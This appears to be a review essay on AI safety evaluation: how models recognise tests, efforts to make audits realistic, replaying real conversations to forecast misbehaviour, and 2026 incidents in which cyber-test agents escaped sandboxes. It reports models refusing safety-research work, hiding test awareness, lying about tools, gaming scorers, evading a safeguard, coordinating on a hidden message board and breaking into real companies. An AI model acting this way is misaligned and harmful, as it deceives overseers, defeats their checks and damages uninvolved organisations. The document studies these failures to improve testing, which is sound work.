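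In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) compared each test transcript with a set of real ones, in pairs, and asked a judge model which transcript in each pair was real. The realism win rate is the fraction of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the test. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell test transcripts from real ones, and 0% means it identifies the test every time. If the judge is the same model that took the test, the win rate is roughly its error rate on a paired test of prompted awareness.

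Ahlqvist and colleagues treat stated awareness as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Performance when asked directly is probably closer to an upper bound, since the question makes the model look for clues it might otherwise have ignored.

### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

A model may recognise a test because the environment is clumsy (a tool returns an impossible result) or because the task is unusual (someone asks it to retrain its own successor). To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues took records of AISI staff using Claude Code and had a language model summarise each session as a task. They then ran those ordinary tasks through their test scaffold, with another model simulating the user and the tools. Since the tasks were real, any remaining difference from real use had to come from the environment.

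The Claude models tested could hardly tell these simulated sessions from the real ones. In the paired comparison, most did worse than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the scaffold and the original Petri, it judged the original Petri's more test-like 74% of the time.

AISI's actual test used different tasks, which gave the models chances to sabotage safety research inside an AI company. The models readily identified these transcripts as tests, often because the stakes were so high. In the same scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively. AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models, but it warned that a model might sabotage research only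 when it was confident it would not be caught.

One result did carry over to real use. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the simulation, and AISI's staff then encountered two such refusals in their own work. In one, Sonnet 4.5 declined to format text describing the test scenarios. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they suggest the refusals weren't just a reaction to being tested.

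A more realistic environment helps little when the task itself is suspicious. Kissane and colleagues built a scenario in which a model learned of its coming shutdown and could prevent it. Even when they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy, the win rate stayed near 0% against a mix of real transcripts. A more plausible story raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise reports that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is.

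Souly and colleagues argue that such a test may still be representative, because a model would be just as suspicious if it met the same task in real use, so t and r in the formula would both be high. There is some support for this, as Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful conversations as tests when it judged pairs of real ones. But when Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 answer harmful requests from real users, the models mentioned testing only about 1% of the time. Those were single replies in a chat, and an agent with access to a company's systems might be more suspicious. Both t and r therefore need to be measured before they are treated as equal, and replaying real conversations is one way to do that. A high r would also be a danger in itself, because a model that expects tests everywhere may mistake a real system for a simulated one.

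### Making simulations harder to recognise

Anthropic added a realism filter to Petri in January 2026. A separate model checks each of the auditor's moves and returns implausible ones for rewriting. The filter and rewritten scenarios together cut Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The filter alone cut it by 37.2%, and the new scenarios alone by 21.7%.

Kissane and colleagues' collection of real materials raised the win rate more, at least in coding. In five scenarios that gave a model an incentive to cheat on an impossible programming task, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

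Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two further techniques in September 2026. The first uses extra computation on each of the auditor's moves by having a copy of the target criticise the auditor's drafts. In the main version, four drafts each go through two rounds of criticism and revision, then enter a knockout tournament. The second, Petri Dish, runs the target inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models, so that it receives a genuine system prompt and tool definitions.

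The target also judged the win rate. The first technique's results cover up to 149 scenarios of all kinds, and the second's cover 24 coding scenarios:

| Target | Plain Petri, all scenarios | Extra computation | Plain Petri, coding | Real coding scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

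The relative gains are large, but every figure is far below 50%. The scaffold's gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and the scaffold did not reduce stated awareness. Combining the scaffold with the extra computation gave the highest win rate for every target in the coding scenarios, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

The extra computation could have gone into longer tests instead. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this by giving the auditor 235 turns, spread over several attempts, instead of the usual 30. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the most realistic of those attempts reached a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for the refined moves. (The set of real transcripts was smaller here, so the figures differ slightly from the table.) However, the most worrying attempt drew out more bad behaviour than the refined test did. More turns are therefore probably the better use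 of the computation for a tester who wants to find as many faults as possible. Making the test more realistic is better for a tester who fears that the model is behaving well because it suspects a test.

They also repeated AISI's check with ordinary tasks, starting from the first message of each of 50 real coding sessions. No single technique got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to a win rate of 20%, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's near-chance results. The newer models may be better at recognising a simulation. The comparison was also harder to pass, because the judge saw the simulated and real versions of the same task. Either way, a scaffold that fooled the models of late 2025 needs checking again with each new model.

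### What more realistic tests find

If models were behaving well only because they noticed the test, more realistic tests should reveal more misbehaviour. The evidence is mixed. Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible programming tasks about as often after Kissane and colleagues made them more realistic as before. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, the score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5.

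Their transcripts suggest why. In one scenario, the target model acts as the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. Plain Petri made this explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined version, the instructions read like those of an ordinary online shop and the user wrote like an ordinary customer. Sonnet 4.6 ran the search and returned a ranked list of sellers, and only caught itself a turn later.

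In another scenario, the target monitors emissions at a power station. In the plain version, GPT-5.5 found falsified figures, was ordered to stand down and alerted the regulator anyway. The refined version had no such order and no falsified report in progress, and the plant manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the authorised channel and left further action to management.

In both cases the refinement changed the test's realism but also made the harm less obvious and the pressure weaker. A different score therefore doesn't prove that the model had been responding to signs of a test. Anthropic encountered a simpler version of this problem when it used its realism filter. Several models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because the temptation now came later, among mundane details, and some of them missed it.

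Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar that tested Google's Gemini agents using Gram, a framework similar to Petri. More realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

This is a good reason to distrust earlier alarming scores as estimates of how often sabotage would happen in ordinary use. A nudge gives a model a reason to misbehave, and a crude environment may make sabotage look like the expected move in a game. AISI's test of Astra supports this, since clearer instructions almost eliminated the attacks. The earlier scores still show that a model can be pushed into sabotage, and real users, attackers and badly written instructions push models too. A near-zero rate without nudges is weak evidence of how a model behaves with them. Testers also can't correct the old scores by lowering them all, because the Claude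 models became more worrying when the tests became more realistic.

### SayDo and the question of cause

Another approach is to compare runs of the same test where the model mentioned testing with runs where it didn't. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) did this with a benchmark for models that control robots. Each of its eleven tasks pairs an innocent instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, a colleague asks for a buffer solution, and the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. The settings range from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. Models often suspected a test when the danger appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before it.

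DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning suggested suspicion. If suspicion caused the difference, simulated tests would underestimate how dangerous these models are in real robots.

The comparison can't establish that, because Alt did not control which episodes made a model suspicious. An obvious danger could make a model both suspect a test and refuse. Suspicion and unsafe actions also varied with the setting. Among episodes with visible reasoning, suspicion appeared in 19% of those with a single answer and 6% of those with step-by-step control. Across all six models in the benchmark, unsafe actions occurred in 21% of single-answer episodes and 43% of step-by-step ones. Four of the six settings were single-answer.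 Even if suspicion had no effect, this mix of settings would produce unsafe rates of about 24% in suspicious episodes and 29% in the rest. DeepSeek's unsafe rate differed far more between settings (2% in chat and 80% in the simulator), so the setting could explain more of its gap between suspicious and other episodes.

Even if the whole gap were causal, its effect on the overall score would be modest. With suspicion in 19% of test runs and none in real use, the formula gives an underestimate of just under 3 percentage points. Suspicion also didn't always lead to safer behaviour. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation that "probably wants the pour done", and poured the bleach into the acid.

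To show that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers need to change the suspicion while keeping the task the same. They try to do this by steering, which is adding a pattern to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) to strengthen or weaken a concept. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness changes safety behaviour, with effects that differ between models. A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an Anthropic experiment on Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing some features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing much less and misbehave more.

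That is better evidence than a comparison of episodes, but *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) identifies a weakness. The pattern that researchers add may overlap with the model's representation of refusal. Steering could then directly make a model refuse less, regardless of whether it classifies the situation as a test. The paper locates neurons involved in both evaluation awareness and refusal.

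### Awareness that models don't state

A model can recognise a test without saying so. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the model's evaluation awareness significant and "not always verbalized". Efforts to reduce stated awareness may therefore leave a model that still recognises tests but no longer mentions them. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' coding tests, adding the extra computation to the real scaffold cut Opus 4.7's score for stated awareness from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model could still pick out the tests in most comparisons.

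In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in six open-weight models. They compared each model's activations after phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the difference to score how test-like other prompts were. At each model's best layer, a random benchmark question scored higher than a random real message more than 70% of the time. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The score barely predicted which prompts would produce a remark about testing, with correlations below 0.19.

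This internal signal may not be awareness. Benchmark questions differ from real chats in style and subject, and the signal could reflect those differences without the model recognising a test. Steering along the same direction did make models talk about testing more, so the signal is connected in some way to the idea of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that measures of awareness are barely correlated across open models. A claim that a model is "evaluation-aware" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure used.

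### Letting a model judge realism

The realism win rate depends heavily on the judge. Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness*, showed judges each pair of transcripts in both orders. Sonnet 4.5 was 30 to 43 percentage points more likely to call the test transcript realistic when it came second, while Opus 4.5 was 7 to 9 points more likely.

Menon also had the judges rate each transcript on its own from 0 to 10. Every test transcript's average score was below that of every real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the tests won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. The experiment used only ten test transcripts and ten real ones, but the gap is large. Kissane and colleagues also used Sonnet 4.5 as the judge when they measured a rise to 32.8%. That improvement is probably real, since their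 other measures were consistent with it, but the 32.8% figure may be much too high.

The choice of real transcripts also affects the result. If they are all routine coding sessions, a judge can succeed by picking the transcript with higher stakes, without noticing anything wrong with the simulation.

Ahlqvist and colleagues' method gives the judge even more influence, because copies of the target criticise and select the moves in its own test. A model could help itself pass by steering the auditor towards harmless scenarios, leaving clues for itself, or calling obvious tests realistic so that the testers stop improving them. The researchers saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning and expect they could detect it in current models. Using a different model as critic would reduce this opportunity, and in early experiments other judges still made the tests more realistic.

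## Replaying real conversations and checking the predictions after release

A developer can test a new model on real conversations instead of inventing scenarios and trying to make them lifelike. In deployment simulation, the developer takes conversations people had with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. The developer uses this count to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in public, and can check the forecast after release.

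### Making the forecast

OpenAI announced the method in June 2026, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set it out in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
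3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading prompt for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the rates.

The researchers write 5.4→5.2 for GPT-5.4 continuing conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. They forecast that the rate of a given misbehaviour in real use, r(5.4), will equal the rate in these continuations, r(5.4→5.2).

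The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users would react to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### Four releases and twenty kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. GPT-5 graded the replies.

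They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that covers nine of the categories and is made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. In 13 cases that Challenging Prompts also covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where it had found no failures in any model and so couldn't predict a change. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16.

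Forecast and real rates also correlated strongly, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and remain so from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates reused as forecasts.

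Individual categories show more clearly where the simulation helped. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

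The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which is the kind of warning a developer needs before a release. But its forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. That forecast was below GPT-5.2's real rate, so it implied a fall, but the rate tripled.

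Overall, the simulation did no better than a forecast of no change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measured how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true, so a few large errors could outweigh many small gains.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast of no change must do badly in those categories, and nobody knows before release which they will be. A developer would instead have seen eight forecasts that differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least that factor, and in five of them the real rate then moved in the forecast direction. Comparing one simulated rate with another, as the researchers did when they tested direction, is probably safer because any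 constant error in the simulation cancels out.

OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and the advantage in categories with large changes, but leaves out the result across all 20 categories.

The audit for new misbehaviour has one success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of a simulated release would have found it in time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers ran the audit afterwards and the behaviour was fairly common.

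### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations (5.4→5.4). The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

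The first bracketed factor measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the simulated environment. If one is above 1 and the other below 1, the forecast may look accurate because the two errors cancel out.

For GPT-5.4, the conversations alone would have made the forecast wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. Since the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, the test environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the software they used to collect replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. If they are right, that is good news, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can foresee what people will ask. But forecasts made with the corrected software still need checking against real use.

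The choice of conversations also matters, because rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions. Even so, it may be better to use the most recent conversations than to draw on a longer period, as the study did.

### Whether models recognise a replay

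Replay should reduce evaluation awareness because the model reads a real person's words. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

The model's reasoning shows the same pattern. GPT-5.2 mentioned that its alignment might be under test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in conventional alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones, a difference too small to bias the measured rates of misbehaviour much.

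In this experiment, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the candidate has to continue an older model's conversations. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had six models judge real conversations that each of the six had taken part in. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. The effect persisted when the judges rewrote up to nine of the last messages, so replacing a single reply won't remove it. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did.

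A model might also notice that it didn't write the earlier replies. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies this with transcripts in which the model appears to be partway through a series of harmful actions. A good model should stop and admit what has happened. But a misaligned model could pass this test by admitting only to actions it recognised as someone else's, and still hide its own.

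### Replaying the work of agents

Coding agents are harder to replay than chats because each step may depend on files, websites and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used the coding agent Codex.

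The simulator worked much better when it had the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session in random order and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

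That may overstate the realism. Menon found that judges' choices in such pairs can depend heavily on which item comes first, and a judge that chose only by position would score 50% when the order is random. This judge did spot the cruder simulations, so it was not just guessing. GPT-5.4 showed the misbehaviour at similar rates in simulated and real sessions, which is better evidence of realism.

The original record is less useful when the new model takes a different route through the task. Replays are therefore likely to become less accurate as the new model differs more from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

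When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra before its release, the model produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. It never tried to get around Codex's Auto-Review safeguard, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of cases. In a later note to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

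LURE, a method by Igor Ivanov and David Africa, also replays real agent sessions but adds a test request at the end. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, the resulting tests are almost as realistic as genuine conversations. The testers choose the request, so they can give a model a rare temptation thousands of times without waiting for a user to provide one. But because no user made these requests, the testers can't use the failure rate to predict how often the failure will occur in real use. An unusual request at the end may also look like a test.

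### Using public conversations

Outside evaluators can't normally see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

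Public chat data is useful for predicting behaviour in ordinary chat but much less so for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents' work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

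Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader only raised the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as fact. Without the reasoning, a grader has little chance of noticing that the answer was a guess.

### Checking simulated passes against real devices

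Deployment simulation forecasts how often something will go wrong. A tester may also want to know whether a model that passes a particular test in a simulator would also pass it in the real world. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with smart-home devices, where a failure does no harm.

Researchers ran the same tasks in a simulator and in a real home, where a camera monitored the lights. They first checked that the camera could reliably distinguish on from off. If it couldn't, for example because the daylight had changed, they recorded no verdict instead of counting the trial as a pass. Their main measure, false clearance risk, is the probability that a task that passed in the simulator fails in reality.

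The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights. How many of those passes were false depended on what counted as success:

| Requirement | Failures in the real home |
|---|---|
| The new state appears as soon as the command returns | 240 of 240 |
| The home's software reports the new state at the set time | 20 of 240 |
| The camera sees the new state at the set time | 42 of 240 |
| The light reaches the right state in the end | 0 of 240 |

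The camera failures occurred when the system switched a light off and checked within a quarter of a second. The false clearance risk was 17.5% by the camera's standard and zero once the light had settled. These trials followed fixed plans, but an AI agent that chose its own actions produced the same pattern, with 12 early failures and no final ones in 32 trials. A brief delay doesn't matter for a lamp, but it could if an agent took its next step as though a heater were already off.

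Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict the false passes. For each type of action with k failures in n earlier passes, they estimated the risk as (k + ½)/(n + 1), so that a few clean trials would not give an estimate of zero. They fixed these estimates before testing a new arrangement, in which opening or closing a door controlled a lamp.

Here the passes came from the home's real control software with virtual devices attached, rather than from the simulator. The researchers' estimates beat a cruder forecast that ignored the type of action in all eleven sessions, but a simple table of each device's past delays beat the estimates in seven of the last eight. The average squared error in those eight sessions was 0.034 for the table, 0.088 for the estimates and 0.317 for trusting every pass. A device's own record was more useful than a general rule, at least while conditions stayed the same.

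Adding a second simulator didn't help. It gave the same result as the first on every trial that both could assess, including trials that passed in both simulators but failed in the home. Requiring matching results from both reduced the false clearance risk by 1.25 percentage points, but only because the second simulator couldn't assess the fastest checks, which made up a quarter of the trials.

The failure rates also don't carry over to other buildings. At two further sites, the home software reported a new state only after the device had confirmed it, and Zhan and colleagues found no false passes in either the reported or the final state. A tester elsewhere could reuse the procedure but would need to measure the risk again.

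### Fixing the prediction and measuring the outcome

For language models too, agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts outcomes. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank models from several companies and compared the ranking with published results from Anthropic's Petri. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the 11 models in both rankings. Petri's simulated scenarios target serious misconduct, so the correlation could mean that ordinary chats reveal a tendency towards it. Alternatively, both methods may mainly detect common faults, such as made-up facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and comparing more tests with each other wouldn't settle it.

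A check against reality requires the tester to fix the prediction before seeing the outcome. OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 shows how much this matters. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler forecasts. The p-values below give the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were really no better:

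| Version | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts that OpenAI had before the release were not significantly better than either alternative at the usual 0.05 level. The forecasts in the table of misbehaviours above date from April. Williams and colleagues report all three stages and say that the last result against Challenging Prompts shouldn't count as confirmation. This history shows that the method's advantage depended on changes made after the release.

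The tester also has to measure the outcome in the same way as the prediction. If one grader produced the forecast and a stricter one checked the real conversations, the rate would seem to rise even if the model behaved as predicted.

Using the same grader before and after release means that its blind spots affect both measurements. If a model lies in 200 of every 100,000 replies and the grader catches half of the lies, the forecast and the later measurement will both be about 100, and the prediction will look accurate. This check can validate the sample of conversations and the simulated environment, but not the grader. Many of OpenAI's graders rely on the model's written reasoning to identify its intentions, so a model that learned to hide its intentions there could pass both before and after release.

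Zhan and colleagues' camera addressed this problem because it didn't depend on what the home's software reported. Testers of language models could use people's complaints, records of what happened on a computer, or careful human review of a sample. This evidence is slower to collect, but it can expose errors that the grader makes every time.

Developers will never be able to check some forecasts. If a developer cancels a release because of an unfavourable forecast, as OpenAI might have done with GPT-6.1 Astra had replay revealed the problem, there will be no public use to compare with the forecast. If it fixes the fault before release, the rate measured afterwards will describe a different model. Published comparisons will therefore come mostly from models that looked safe enough to release.

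### What replay cannot reach

Replay can detect only behaviour that occurs in the conversations it uses. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 concerns a dangerous subject and the model fails in 1 of every 1,000 of those, or 1 in 10 million overall. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 100 dangerous ones and probably no failures. A sample of 10,000 dangerous conversations would contain about ten failures, and the tester could multiply the failure rate in that sample by 1/10,000 to get the overall rate.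 This works only if the tester can recognise dangerous conversations and has enough of them.

The sample behind OpenAI's forecasts for public use left out business accounts, outside developers who build on the models, Codex users, conversations with attached files and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A company that plans to build a model into its own products therefore can't assume that the measured rates apply to those products.

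Reweighting old conversations can't add requests that nobody has made yet. A new model may come with new tools, or attract people who want it to do things its predecessor couldn't. Attackers also change their methods as they learn what works, but replayed conversations contain only their old methods. Few people had reason to ask earlier models to break into a well-defended network, so such requests are rare in old conversations, no matter how many conversations a developer replays.

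## When cyber tests reached real systems: the incidents of 2026 and their lessons

Tests of hacking ability still need purpose-built environments that keep the model away from real systems while its cyber safeguards are off. Between January and July 2026, this separation failed in three settings, and AI models attacked organisations that were not involved in the tests.

| | OpenAI | Irregular | AISI |
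|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Can a model turn a software flaw into a working attack? | Can a model break into an invented company? | How does a new cyber range compare with an old one? |
| Internet access | None intended, but a shared service had a connection | None intended, but the connection was open | Open by choice |
| Instructions | Attack a given program through a given flaw | No internet access; in Anthropic's tests, no limits on where to search | Attack certain networks, avoid certain systems; no rules for using the internet |
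| Scale | About 700 agents joined the attack | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Discovery | OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began | Anthropic found its cases three to seven months later | AISI's security team noticed after three days |

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model attacks a flawed program to retrieve a flag. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained for persistence and did not plan to release. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that the sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through a shared internal service that could reach the internet. The isolation therefore depended on the security of that service.

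OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

- **Late May.** During training runs, an internal team saw an agent using the service to exchange messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- **5 July.** The service had broken down, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws.
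- **7 July.** Cyber tests resumed. The next day, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led OpenAI's investigators to the agents, and a day later they connected them to the Hugging Face break-in.

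The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board, although other staff had seen it. OpenAI therefore repaired the service but did not address the agents' tendency to look for a way around it. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery that OpenAI's models had attacked another company.

Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

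METR investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test were on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, these agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. METR's staff had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, so this account of the motive is less certain than the sequence of events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges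 that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

### The open connection at Irregular

Anthropic began searching its old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which occurred in six of 141,006 runs, all in test environments from Irregular. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as the invented target. Claude Mythos 5 ran its own code on 15 outside systems and then entered a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application.

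The earliest of these runs dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

The search had also missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. This brought the total to seven runs, Anthropic disclosed in September.

Six in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure how readily a model attacks real systems it can reach, because the total includes every run that Anthropic thought could have had internet access, whether or not the model found the connection or had any reason to use it. Four of the six runs also came from a single scenario, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

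Other developers learned of their cases from Irregular. On 29 July, it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website, and OpenAI (2026) made this public on 4 August. Meta confirmed a day later that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta with concerns about its containment, live detection of unusual behaviour and process for authorising weaker safeguards for tests.

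Google took longer to acknowledge its incidents. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked. Gemini was already inside each company's systems when, according to Google, it identified the company as real and stopped.

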